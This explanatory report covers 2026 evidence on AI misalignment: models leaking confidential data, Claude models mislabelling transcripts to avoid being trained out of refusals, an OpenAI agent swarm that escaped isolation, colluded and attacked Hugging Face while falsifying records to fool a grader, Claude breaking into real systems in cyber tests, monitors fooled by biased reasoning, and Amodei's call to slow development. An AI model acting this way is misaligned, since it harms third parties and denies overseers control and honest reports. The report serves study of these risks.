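In a third scenario, an agent believed that its company was publishing a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 coached a frightened employee, who then raised the matter with outside researchers. Lynch and colleagues could not measure how often such coaching happens because each step looks reasonable by itself.

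The mislabelling result came mostly from single calls, in which a model reads a transcript and answers once, without tools. The transcripts showed Claude refusing an instruction, such as one to support mass surveillance, on moral grounds, and the correct label was "non-compliant". Some prompts said this label would help train future models out of such refusals. With those prompts, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74%. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rates fell to 17% and 3%. Models from other developers rarely mislabelled the transcripts, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models in particular would be likely to defend.

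A model that answers once is much closer to a chatbot than to an agent, so these high rates count against the idea that misalignment requires tools or long tasks. In a small agent version with 10 runs per model, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled every time, up from 62% in single calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 82% to 70%. The set-ups differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results show no consistent increase in mislabelling when models work as agents.

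Lynch and colleagues warn against using any of these rates to rank models, because they revised the scenarios after testing them on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The samples are also small, so a model that fails in none of 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

### How far the fix goes

Kutasov and colleagues report in a shorter public version of their paper that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test.

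A perfect score is weaker evidence of a general improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained them on scenarios that resembled the test. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues also report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 or later models on those scenarios, so their scores are stronger evidence. But newer models' training text may have included descriptions of the blackmail study, which is partly why Kutasov and colleagues used older models in their experiments.

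Most of the evidence on the remedies comes from small and medium-sized models and from three kinds of temptation. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods may work less well as models become more capable, and that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Good results on the blackmail test did not rule out problems in other situations. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic did not identify the incident until August.

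## What have real incidents shown, and what does Amodei conclude from them?

The January 2026 intrusion was one of several incidents that year in which agents did harm outside a simulation. Amodei published his fullest argument about AI autonomy in the same month, before Anthropic or OpenAI had disclosed any of these cases. In September he cited them in a call to slow AI development.

### Amodei's argument before the incidents

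In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described what "powerful AI" could do for medicine, economic growth and peace. He defined it there, and again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can. It can work alone on assigned tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Because the definition includes autonomy, a system that only chats does not meet it, however clever it is.

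In the January essay, Amodei discusses what he calls autonomy risks, meaning what such a country might do in pursuit of its own aims. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends on whether it might choose to. He disagrees with people who say it never would because developers train models to do as they are told, since models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated without anyone intending it. He is also unconvinced that training on many different goals must teach a model to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He considers this a vague argument that people mistake for proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

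Amodei's own argument assumes less. He argues that training is hard to control and produces strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models take on longer tasks, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate rebellious AIs from fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is in a video game it has to win. His argument does not depend on predicting which. He thinks "the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" makes disaster plausible, but not inevitable or the default outcome.

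The argument gives no way to estimate how likely disaster is, since "some fraction" of behaviours could be a tenth or a billionth. Amodei does respond to people who expect existing checks to work. Companies use similar training methods, so their models may all fail in the same way, which could leave no well-behaved AIs to restrain the bad ones. Tests before release might miss a misaligned model if it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of its tests.

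He proposed four defences:

- Developers should train models to have a stable, good character. For Claude this mainly means the constitution, and Amodei thought it feasible that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never go against its spirit.
- Researchers should study the inner workings of models, to find deception that their behaviour does not reveal.
- Companies should monitor models in use and publish the problems they find, so that others can look for the same ones.
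- Industry and governments should coordinate, starting with laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents, published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. A chatbot could have written the same text, but a person would have had to publish it.

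A much larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

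OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of one another, and one set up an unauthorised message board. Within days about 1,200 agents had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

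The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

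Together, the agents achieved things that none could have done alone. One acted as organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the group. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

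Confusion about the rules explains little of this. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) quoted an agent that recognised the attack as outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Another decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained. Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

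The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. Their data covers only agents that had used the message board, so 700 out of 1,200 is not a rate for agents in general.

### Seven runs at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The January case brought the total to seven, and a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

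In each run, Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The environment, built by the testing company Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake, although Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had turned off the filters that stop released models from hacking, as is standard in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

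| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took login details and got into a database of real records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
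| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But that total counts runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, so the rate does not show how a model behaves once it finds an open connection. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

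Willison called the incidents "similar (albeit less impressive)" to OpenAI's. Claude worked alone in each run and used basic techniques, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

### Containment, mistaken belief or misalignment?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but its view changed over the next six weeks.

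Containment failed. Nobody had verified that the environment was sealed, nobody was watching the runs live, and the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But the open connection explains only how Claude could reach real companies. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

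Anthropic's July account attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a model told that everything is simulated could attack a real company without meaning any harm. This explanation does not fit Opus 4.7 well, because it recognised that the company was real. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target had the same name. It therefore mistakenly believed that it had permission to attack, and it made almost no effort to check. When researchers replayed parts of its runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

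Mythos 5 is the more troubling case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), researchers gave separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run. Those copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system.

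The researchers also replayed the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but attacked about as often as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a sincere mistake had caused the attack, weakening the mistaken belief should have made the attack less likely.

The internal model had seemed the most reassuring in July because it stopped unprompted. But in most replays it kept attacking, and Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck. Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the situation was simulated, which was true.

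Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The company also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It found no sign that any model had goals beyond its task, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when Claude is not being asked to carry out a cyberattack.

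Biased reasoning also weakens oversight. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

The cause is still uncertain. Anthropic suspects that training exercises that reward cheating played a part. In April it stopped all changes to its exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. But its September study found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

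Most of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the incidents independently, for eight weeks at first, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but that is separate work based only on Anthropic's written report.

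### From "very low" to "low"

In the report they reviewed, the *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The estimate covers catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging safety research or escaping by copying itself.

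In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's detailed arguments still supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of those arguments. The new rating therefore reflects lower confidence more than a new estimate of how models behave.

Mowshowitz agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a badly misaligned model, but it had overlooked three real break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Mowshowitz overstated this point by writing that Claude had open internet access 141,006 times, which is the number of runs in which it could have had access. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic's analysis concentrates on models that do harm deliberately, whereas most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of pursuing something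 else.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gave less weight to the document's material on agents than to the disclosure in its title, which is about conversations and possible misuse by people.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

In January, Amodei wrote that much stronger action against AI risks would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September, he was convinced that AI companies had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly the summer, and Hugging Face had been attacked. He thinks every leading AI company should treat the attack as if it had happened to them.

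Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers now have real failures to study and a reason to want more time.

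The damage at Hugging Face was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could cause a catastrophe. He forecasts that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His argument concerns how much harm agents can do rather than how often they misbehave.

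The forecast assumes that capability will rise quickly while alignment and defences fail to keep up. The incident supports part of this, because hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds. But they were trying to pass a test, and it is unclear why such a group would keep a botnet afterwards. The group might not need a lasting motive, though, if seizing computers on a huge scale became a useful way to pass.

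Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek wider agreements, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers had received such access, and noted that the arrangement raised questions about independence.

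In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei argues that whether people lose control of AI depends on developers rather than chance: how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

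### Too much alarm or too little?

There is a good case that Anthropic's incidents were mainly a security problem. A sealed environment would have prevented all of them, and Anthropic thought clear instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The case is weaker for OpenAI, because its agents broke through their isolation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

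Amodei acknowledges that warnings like his lead people to accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it. The suspicion is reasonable, because a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises the model, and rules that bind every company could protect one that is already ahead. But the most alarming evidence comes from a competitor's models, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, though it did get free use of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's revised account of its own incidents was also less flattering to Claude than the first.

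Others think Anthropic is doing too little. In August, when Anthropic was not broadly slowing its development, the AI analyst ChrisGPT told Axios that the company would probably reach human-level AI first if it carried on while competitors slowed down. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
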